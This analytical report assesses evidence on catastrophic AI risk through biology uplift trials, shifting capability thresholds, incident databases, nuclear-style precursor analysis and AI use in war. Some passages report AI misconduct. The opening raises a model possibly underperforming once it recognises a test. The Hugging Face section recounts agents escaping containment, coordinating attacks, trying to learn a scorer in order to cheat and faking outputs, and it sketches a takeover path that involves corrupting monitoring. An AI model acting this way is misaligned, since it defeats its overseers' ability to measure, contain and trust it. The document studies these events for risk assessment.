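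Anthropic's trials of biological uplift, meaning how much a model improves people's performance, show that it can be hard to tell how close a model is to a threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on laboratory protocols to 1.82 times the baseline, and Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just below the 2-times level that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. It may have been worse at the task, or it may have recognised the trial and underperformed. The trials were small and their results were published without confidence intervals, so the difference could also be chance.

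Cheating can inflate a model's test score, and deliberate underperformance can lower it. Testers can often detect cheating by reviewing what the model did, but it is harder to prove that a model could have done better. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is below a threshold if the model can tell when it is being tested.

### The biology trial

Even an accurate test score may be a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). The same post discusses the lessons of a laboratory trial that tested whether such knowledge would help beginners do the practical work.

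In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

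Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, but this difference narrowly missed significance. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

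The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a large effect. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues pooled data from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate counts against a fivefold effect but doesn't rule out a doubling, the effect size that Anterola and colleagues suggest for a biological trigger.

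By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on computer-based tests, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could. In the laboratory, models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, and 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

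Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's results. Their median prediction was a 27 per cent success rate with AI and 12 per cent without it. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 40 and 30 per cent. The researchers also asked how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned the trial's results. It would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent.

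These forecasts link a test result to the probability of a severe event, which is close to what a trend line needs. But they are all opinions, and they differed greatly. Before seeing the results, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. On the median figures, a fivefold effect in the laboratory only roughly doubles the risk of an outbreak, so the score would rise faster than the danger.

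The trial is also out of date. Companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. METR's post proposes running one every six months. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for this industry, but it took a team of four more than a year to organise. The result is a useful baseline for beginners using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't show whether a model released in late 2026 would help them, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

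### Crossed thresholds without a catastrophe

Companies have nevertheless declared that their models have crossed thresholds, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed CB-1 in May 2025. In April 2026 the company judged that Mythos Preview was at that level and had not crossed CB-2.

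A company can treat a threshold as crossed without proof that its model has the relevant ability. Anthropic applied CB-1 to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the ability through testing. A company that waited for proof would have declared the same model below the threshold.

By December 2026, nobody appeared to have reported a mass-casualty attack of the kind these thresholds are meant to prevent. This is weak evidence that the risk is low. If Astra's release had created a 10 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, the chance of having none in the first three months would still be 97 per cent. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly chance was below 1 per cent.

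Finding out why nothing has happened would be more informative. Safeguards may have stopped attackers, in which case developers should have records of serious attempts they blocked, and the danger would return if somebody stole a model or removed its filters. Zhang's results cast some doubt on this explanation, at least for the models in that study, because 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

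Alternatively, attackers may have lacked something else in the sufficient set, such as materials, practical skill or the wish to kill many people. The laboratory trial supports this for beginners. About 95 per cent of its participants failed even though they could use any of Anthropic's models, presumably including Opus 4, without the usual filters. But the participants were mostly students working alone, and an organised group could recruit someone with the missing skills.

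The threshold may also be low, perhaps deliberately. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. If a threshold is meant to leave time for preparation, a crossing without a disaster is the outcome its designers hoped for.

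These explanations lead to different decisions. A developer could relax its safeguards if the threshold turned out to be far too low, but not if the safeguards were the reason that nothing had happened. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show which explanation is right, so investigators need records of blocked attempts and failed plots, and tests of the same model with its safeguards switched off.

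### Thresholds that move

A trend line also can't show how close AI is to a threshold if the threshold moves. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger but said that the exact threshold was "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped the category when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, without settling where the threshold was. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated network attack in most of its runs.

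Anthropic's old policy had never set a threshold for this ability, so nobody can say whether Mythos Preview would have crossed one. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it dropped its unfulfilled commitment to set a threshold, while the ability was improving quickly.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has changed less visibly, because every version refers to a doubling in the rate of progress but the baseline differs. Anterola and colleagues report that policies up to version 3.0 compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024. By April 2026, the baseline was the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In the version that took effect in July, it was the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If progress averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, but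 15 in the fastest sustained stretch of that period, switching from the first baseline to the latest would raise the threshold from 20 points a year to 30.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as when a test becomes too easy or models that seem harmless meet the threshold's literal wording. But a company trying to escape an inconvenient limit can give the same reasons. A simple safeguard would be to test the next model against both the old and new thresholds and publish both results. If the model crossed only the old one, outsiders could see what the revision had changed and ask the company to justify it.

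### A threshold on the rate of progress

For AI systems that speed up AI research, Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the rate of progress, because nobody has a good model of how such systems would cause harm. A developer would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as the historical trend for at least three months. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Measure progress.** They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score and can take in new tests as models master the old ones.
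2. **Set a baseline.** They calculate how many points a year a company gained during a fixed earlier period. If the baseline were always the previous year, progress could double every year and the ratio would never rise above 2.
3. **Compare the newest model.** They divide the gain since an earlier leading model, released at least three months before, by the time between the releases, and then divide the result by the baseline.

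Applied to Mythos Preview, the calculation uses scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. This is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two Claude models released about a year apart, is 16.4 points a year:

43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66

Mythos Preview was therefore well below the threshold of 5. It would have needed a score of about 175 to reach it.

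The figure of five comes from OpenAI's policy, which describes a period of several months in which a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling, which Anterola and colleagues take to mean over a year. They argue that the two are equivalent because both produce 12 months of extra progress. Three months at five times the normal speed gives 15 months of progress, and 12 months at twice the normal speed gives 24.

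But the thresholds are equivalent only at those exact speeds. A company that progressed four times as fast as the trend for a year would make four years of progress, 36 months more than normal, without ever reaching a ratio of 5. The proposal therefore catches a short burst but can miss a slower, sustained acceleration that adds much more progress. A limit on the extra progress over any 12 months would catch both.

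Something like a sustained acceleration may already be happening. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

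People disagree about whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold. The company wrote in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. The policy applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling, and 1.9 is very close to 2. However, METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A faster baseline, such as the one in the July policy, would give a lower ratio. Even the top of METR's interval is far below 5, the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose.

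A threshold on the rate of progress can be set without knowing how scores relate to harm, but it depends even more on a stable scale. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. A calculation based on release dates could miss an acceleration for months if the company hadn't yet released the models that showed it.

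Outsiders can't yet check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions on the same grounds and promised a report on where the company stood against its own policy. The reason for the redactions is plausible, but a regulator could receive the scores, dates and baseline in confidence and repeat the calculation without publishing how Anthropic had trained its models.

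## What do incidents and near misses reveal about the risk of a catastrophe?

Test scores are a poor guide to harm, so some researchers count the harm that has already happened. Catastrophes are too rare to count, but smaller incidents are frequent, and a few of them might have become much worse.

### How databases count incidents

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor is almost fully automatic. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (AI could plausibly lead to harm) and events that are neither. The OECD says in one place that this finds about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds about 30.

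A count made this way tends to rise when newspapers write more about AI. It can also rise when they keep writing about the same event, because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and is likely to treat later ones as a new event. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older cases, so a jump around that date could come from the new method. The OECD also does not verify the news reports. One entry concerns layoffs that an anonymous, unverified source attributed to an AI model. The software labelled it an incident because the description linked the model to job losses.

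In 2026 the monitor recorded that year's Global Peace Index, a report on conflicts around the world, as a single incident. The OECD's entry, *AI-Driven Warfare Fuels Record Global Conflict and Civilian Harm*, includes an AI-generated explanation that autonomous drones and algorithmic targeting have directly harmed people. That may well be true, but the entry describes no particular attack and gives no number of deaths. Anyone who also counted press reports of individual strikes would probably count some deaths twice.

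Human editors run the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A study that describes a pattern without identifying separate events counts as an "issue", not an incident. Editors add later articles and lawsuits about an incident to its existing entry, which avoids most duplicates, although they may give a whole campaign one entry and a notable event within it another.

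Even so, the number of entries depends on what the editors have been reading. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025). Atherton's later roundups give 108 for the next three months (2026) and 148 for May to July 2026, which leaves 109 for February to April. The last increase, of 36 per cent, partly reflects where Atherton looked. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched back through its local press, and some of the others record events from 2023 or earlier. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

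The count also gives every entry the same weight. In the same batch, an American strike on an Iranian primary school, reportedly involving an AI targeting system, counts the same as a fake picture of a missing puppy that scammers used to demand a vet's fee.

A third tracker, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), adds little independent evidence. It uses language models to re-sort reports from the AI Incident Database, so it has that database's gaps. To turn any of these counts into a rate, researchers would need to know how much people use AI. If incidents rose by 36 per cent while use doubled, the number of incidents per use would fall by about a third. The OECD notes that incidents have been getting more media attention while falling as a share of all AI news.

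### What quiet years can rule out

Suppose catastrophes of a certain kind happen independently, at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of having none in n years is e^(−rn). The highest rate that n quiet years leave plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that would make so long a quiet period only 5 per cent likely:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

Five years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.6 catastrophes a year, or one every 20 months. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 45 per cent.

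The 0.6 is an upper bound, not an estimate. Five years without a catastrophe would be 95 per cent likely at a rate of 0.01 a year, 78 per cent likely at 0.05, and 8 per cent likely at 0.5, so such a record hardly helps to distinguish a rate of 0.01 from one of 0.05.

The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong for a technology that changes every few months. Attackers in 2022 did not have the models of 2026, so a quiet 2022 tells us little about 2027. The bound on next year's rate depends heavily on how we think the danger has been changing:

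| Assumption about the rate | Highest plausible rate next year, after five quiet years |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 a year |
| Doubles every year | 3.1 a year |
| Halves every year, as defences improve | 0.05 a year |
| Zero until a new model appeared three months ago | 12 a year |

The quiet years can't show which row is right.

### Precursors in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because reactor cores are rarely damaged. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has therefore analysed near misses since 1979. It calls them "precursors" and estimates the probability that each would have led to core damage.

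Analysts use an event tree. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the tree starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of power, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. For a precursor, analysts treat the failures that occurred as certain and assign the other systems their usual failure rates. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and the diesel generators fail to start. The plant still has a steam-driven pump, which fails 5 per cent of the time. If the pump fails, operators have an 80 per cent chance of restoring power in time. The probability of core damage was then 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, even though no damage occurred.

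The Commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage was at least about 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The Commission put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

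Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate even when no accidents have happened. If 1,000 years of reactor operation produced 20 precursors of 1 in 1,000 each, the estimated rate would be 0.02 accidents per 1,000 years, or one in 50,000 years. The 3/n rule, which uses just the absence of accidents, would exclude only rates above one in about 330 years. The extra precision comes from test records for pumps, valves and generators, and from a tree that includes the important routes to an accident.

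AI incident databases leave out many events that a nuclear-style risk analysis would need. Atherton and McGregor count an event as a near miss only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. If a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down, they usually exclude the case. A nuclear analyst would want to know how many other protections had failed before the shutdown worked.

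### Do small accidents predict large ones?

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every serious injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

There is some evidence that minor incidents and near misses can warn of serious accidents. Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with a higher number of minor injuries were more likely to have a fatal accident later. Individual near misses have also come before similar disasters. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania,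 and part of the core melted.

But Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found the opposite in Finnish construction, where fatal accidents tended to be more common when accidents overall were less common. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original records are lost.

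Small accidents seem to predict large ones when they share a cause. Preventing hand injuries at a refinery won't stop it from exploding, but a stuck valve at a nuclear plant can cause either a near miss or a meltdown. Most AI incidents are therefore weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe. Of the 148 entries from May to July, 27 concern scams and impersonation, which have little in common with the release of a pathogen. The 11 on AI agents and cybersecurity are more relevant, because an agent that escapes its developer's control could do much more damage in another setting.

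### The Hugging Face breach as a precursor

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had switched off certain safeguards to see its full extent. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been separate used a shared message board, and that about 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In their recorded reasoning, the agents' most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could cheat without failing.

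The damage was small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the activity inside Hugging Face's systems lasted about two and a half days, and the company said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets.

A precursor analysis would treat the failed barriers as certain failures. These include the separation between agents, their isolation from the internet, and monitoring that should have stopped them sooner. For the breach to cause mass harm, at least four more things would have had to happen:

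- The agents pursued a goal that involved killing people, or that would kill them as a side effect.
- They reached a system on which lives depend, such as one that runs a hospital or a chemical plant.
- They got past that system's own protections, including manual controls.
- Staff and emergency services failed to restore it before many people died.

The first condition is less reassuring than it looks, because the agents broke into Hugging Face when that seemed useful for a test, and breaking into a more dangerous target could seem useful too. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* mentions another breach in June, of an Australian government health portal. But getting into a portal is very different from disabling equipment that keeps patients alive.

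Suppose that after a breach like this one, there is a 1 in 50 chance that agents attack a life-critical system, a 1 in 10 chance that they then disable it, and a 1 in 20 chance that more than 50 people die before it recovers. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of more than 50 deaths. But the three inputs are invented, and no test records exist to correct them. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the chance could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10.

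OpenAI's account of the breach includes earlier warnings. Agents had already used the same internal system to communicate in May and had caused an outage in early July. California sued OpenAI in November and alleges that another agent escaped on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security. It also alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours. If that is true, analysts should expect containment to fail fairly often. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe, but METR and Redwood did not examine safeguards in their investigation.

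Barriers may also fail together. The investigators found false outputs that agents had deliberately created in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The ones they found were tests and easy to notice. But an agent that became good at faking outputs could defeat the monitoring meant to catch it when containment fails.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such events there have been. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped or faked results. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing Fortune, puts the number of escapes and attacks across major laboratories at more than 100. California alleges that OpenAI alone admitted to losing control of agents over 80 times, and that it had made 27 of these cases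 public, at most a third. These allegations are unproven, and not all of the cases were successful attacks.

The law doesn't require companies to report most near misses. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California makes developers report four kinds of incident, three of which count only if physical harm has already occurred. It is unclear whether EU rules cover near misses. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to European regulators, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public software library with packages. The institute recommends that developers report near misses, and suggests protecting those that do from sanctions, as aviation does. Precursor analysis relies on events that caused no disaster, so it would be impossible without such reports.

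People have drawn very different conclusions from the breach. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the breach felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. A full takeover would still require agents to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company, corrupt its monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take over its work, while governments and armies came to depend on the results. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

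But the distance covered isn't a probability. If three of a reactor's four barriers fail, the plant is 75 per cent of the way to core damage in this sense. If the fourth fails once in 1,000 times, the probability of core damage is only 0.1 per cent. If nobody has tested the fourth barrier, the probability could be far higher.

Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, considers the probability of an existential catastrophe "close to zero". It notes that this is his personal estimate and that measuring such failures doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes. The breach should make us less confident that companies can contain their agents, but it is weak evidence about the later steps on which Cotra and Delangue disagree.

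### Why averages mislead when tails are heavy

Past losses are a good guide to future ones if no single event can be much larger than the rest. Road deaths are an example, because even the worst crash adds little to a large country's yearly total. A distribution has a heavy tail if a few very large events account for much of the total. If 99 incidents cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the average rises from $1 million to about $11 million.

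In the simplest model of a heavy tail, a power law, the chance that an event exceeds a size y is proportional to y^(−a). A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail, and if a is 1 or less, the average event size is infinite. If a is 1.1 and every event kills at least one person, the true average is 11 deaths per event, but about two thirds of that comes from the 1 per cent of events with more than 66 deaths. Researchers who had seen no event that large would calculate an average of about 4.

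Researchers may therefore want to estimate the exponent and use it to predict large events from smaller ones. The answer changes enormously with small changes in the exponent:

| Exponent a | Chance that an event with over 50 deaths has over 5,000 | Chance that it has over 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 320,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

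With only 20 events and a best estimate of 1.5, the 95 per cent interval for the exponent would run from about 0.8 to 2.2, which is wider than the range of exponents in the table. Nobody appears to have measured the exponent for AI incidents. Deaths in wars and earthquakes have heavy tails, but that doesn't show that AI harms do. A power law fitted to small incidents would also be unreliable for large ones if those had different causes, as they did at Texas City.

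### Perrier's model of threshold crossings

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to explain how AI losses could come to have a heavy tail. In this model, a quantity α varies at random. It might represent computing power, a system's autonomy or the strength of attacks on it, and Perrier leaves the choice open. While α is below a critical value, α_c, the system remains safe and the loss is zero. Above it, the system jumps to a new state and causes harm. For a large loss y, the main claim is:

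Pr(loss > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

Here η(y) is how far α must go beyond the threshold to cause a loss of y. If η(y) shrinks towards zero as y grows, the chance of an enormous loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. Developers could then limit the risk of catastrophe by keeping α well below the threshold.

However, Perrier later derives a formula in which η(y) grows with y. In the simplest case, a loss 100 times as large requires α to go 100 times as far beyond the threshold. Most crossings might then cause little harm, and preventing small crossings would matter less than preventing large ones. This formula contradicts the earlier version, in which the loss is greatest just past the threshold.

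The paper's worked example doesn't fit its assumptions either. It describes the system by V = x³ − αx, where a stable state x is a low point of V. Such a point exists only when α is above zero, at x = √(α/3). The example therefore has no safe state below the threshold, and the state above it grows continuously from zero instead of jumping.

In the simplest case of the model, large losses are exactly as rare as large values of α, so losses have a heavy tail only if α does. Perrier acknowledges that the result depends on how α is distributed, and calls this a toy model. It uses no data. To test it, researchers would have to find a measurable quantity to stand for α, observe several systems on both sides of a threshold, and record the losses that followed. The model is a reason to look for sudden transitions, but it doesn't estimate how likely one is.

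## How much is AI used in armed conflict, and is that use rising?

Wars could provide some of the evidence about severe harm that civilian incidents don't, because armed forces already use AI to help plan attacks that can kill dozens of people at once. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) writes in its latest yearbook that AI-assisted targeting and autonomous weapons are now in routine use. This is SIPRI's judgement rather than a count, and it covers very different jobs, from sorting satellite images to steering a drone in its last seconds of flight. The evidence is much better for some of these jobs than for others.

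### Software that proposes targets

Decision-support software gathers intelligence and suggests and ranks targets, while a person keeps the authority to approve each strike. The best-documented example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven then suggests which unit should strike a target, and with what weapon.

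American officials have confirmed that AI helped analysts identify potential targets in Iran (*Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

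Nobody appears to have published how many of those targets came from software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Anthropic's Claude, which was part of Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But the military may not have struck all of them, and planners may already have known about them, because the United States had been preparing target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades.

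The most serious claims about AI use in Gaza come from unnamed insiders. The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call reported in 2024 that the army used a system called the Gospel to select buildings and other physical targets, and another called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. According to a summary of their findings by Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics & Peace, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people at one point, and some operators said they spent only 20 seconds on a target, often just checking that it was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described its systems as tools for analysts. It had publicised the Gospel in 2023, so the dispute is mainly about Lavender and how carefully officers checked its suggestions.

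At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks. But the 20-second figure comes from a few people's accounts, and nobody has shown that it was the average. Later reports tend to omit this caveat. *AI & drone warfare reshape global conflict, index says* (Salivio, 2026) reports that AI has cut human review in Gaza to about 20 seconds per strike, and that targeting cycles have shrunk from about a day in the 1990s to "as little as five seconds". The targeting-cycle comparison uses a typical time for the past but the shortest time for the present.

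### Guidance and autonomy in drones

SIPRI describes an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. A drone that a pilot steers by video doesn't qualify, however advanced it is. Some drones fall between the two because an operator picks the target but software steers the final approach, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link.

Ukraine's Saker Scout drone shows how blurred the boundary is between guidance software and an autonomous weapon. According to Vision of Humanity, it can recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and strike after losing its radio or GPS signal. The drone acts as an autonomous weapon if it finds a tank by itself after losing contact, but if the operator had already chosen the tank, the software only provides guidance. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, has said only that the country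 has "partially implemented" autonomy in some devices.

Russia's V2U drone carries an Nvidia chip and reportedly finds targets with no link to an operator. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned mission, circled together and attacked vehicles and civilians. If that account is accurate, it is a clear case of autonomous weapons in combat. But a witness on the ground can't easily tell whether a drone chose its target or followed instructions loaded before launch. Investigators can examine a chip in the wreckage, so the evidence is stronger for the hardware than for how the drones behaved.

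Soldiers also may not use a system's automatic mode much. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian drone maker who said that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of targets, because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software may have improved since.

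### Language models and cyber operations

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. According to Klare, Claude was added in late 2024. Commanders could then ask for a list of sites such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes once the system had reviewed damage reports.

Most of what is known about Claude's wartime role comes from unnamed officials. In March, the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that the American version of Maven ran partly on Claude, but Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. When Anthropic sued the government that month, its lawyers cited press reports that the military had used the company's tools in Iran. Defense One (2026) mentions similar reports about the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

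Anthropic refuses to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The government has since barred the company and recruited others, including OpenAI. A researcher who tracked only Claude would therefore see military use fall, even if the armed forces were using language models more than ever.

Evidence of AI use is thinnest for cyber operations. SIPRI describes persistent hacking between Russia and Ukraine, digital retaliation between Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan's first open use of cyber operations in an armed conflict, in May 2025. It also calls AI "the defining variable in cybersecurity", but its summary of the yearbook doesn't link AI to any of these operations. If a hacker used a model to write malicious code, there might be no evidence of that in the victim's network.

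### What the drone figures count

The *Global Peace Index 2026 Briefing* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026) reports that drone attacks rose by roughly 11,500 per cent between 2018 and 2025, and that 565 armed groups carried out at least one attack in that period. The index scores countries on 23 indicators of safety, conflict and militarisation (*Global Peace Index 2026 Report*, Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026), but it doesn't measure AI.

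The 565 is a running total for eight years. Vision of Humanity's *Record conflicts drive peace to historic low as AI warfare surges* says the total includes criminal cartels, and Vision of Humanity's *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world* adds that some of the groups had no precision weapons seven years earlier. A group that made one drone attack counts as much as one that attacks every day, and it stays on the list, so the total can't fall. The total is good evidence that drones have spread widely, but without yearly figures it can't show how fast.

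The 11,500 per cent rise starts from a small base. Vision of Humanity reports 364 drone strike events in 2018 and over 42,000 in 2025, and attributes about four in five of all events since 2018 to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Reporting has probably improved too, since drones now film many of their own attacks and soldiers post the videos online. The table shows how much the war and better reporting could contribute to the recorded rise. Its figures rest on three illustrative assumptions: the war's share in 2025 was also four in five, none of the 2018 events were part of the war, and researchers recorded only a tenth of attacks in 2018 but all of them in 2025.

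| What the comparison includes | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded events | 364 | 42,000 | 115-fold |
| All events, corrected for poor reporting in 2018 | 3,640 | 42,000 | 12-fold |
| Events outside the Russia–Ukraine war | 364 | 8,400 | 23-fold |
| Events outside that war, corrected for reporting | 3,640 | 8,400 | 2.3-fold |

Drone attacks have therefore almost certainly increased, even under harsh assumptions, but the increase outside one war could be far smaller than the headline figure.

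An "event" can also be almost any size. In June 2025 Ukraine used more than 100 drones to attack several Russian airbases in one coordinated operation, which a database might record as one event or as several. Ukraine could reportedly make nearly five million drones that year, over 100 times the number of events recorded worldwide. If armies switched from single drones to large swarms, the number of events could fall even as they used more drones.

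Most importantly, a drone attack doesn't necessarily use AI. AI could have guided 1 per cent of the 42,000 drone events in 2025 (420) or half of them (21,000), and the series would be the same. The series also leaves out most of what Maven does, because American forces attacked many of its targets in Iran with missiles and bombs rather than drones.

### Deaths fell while AI use was "routine"

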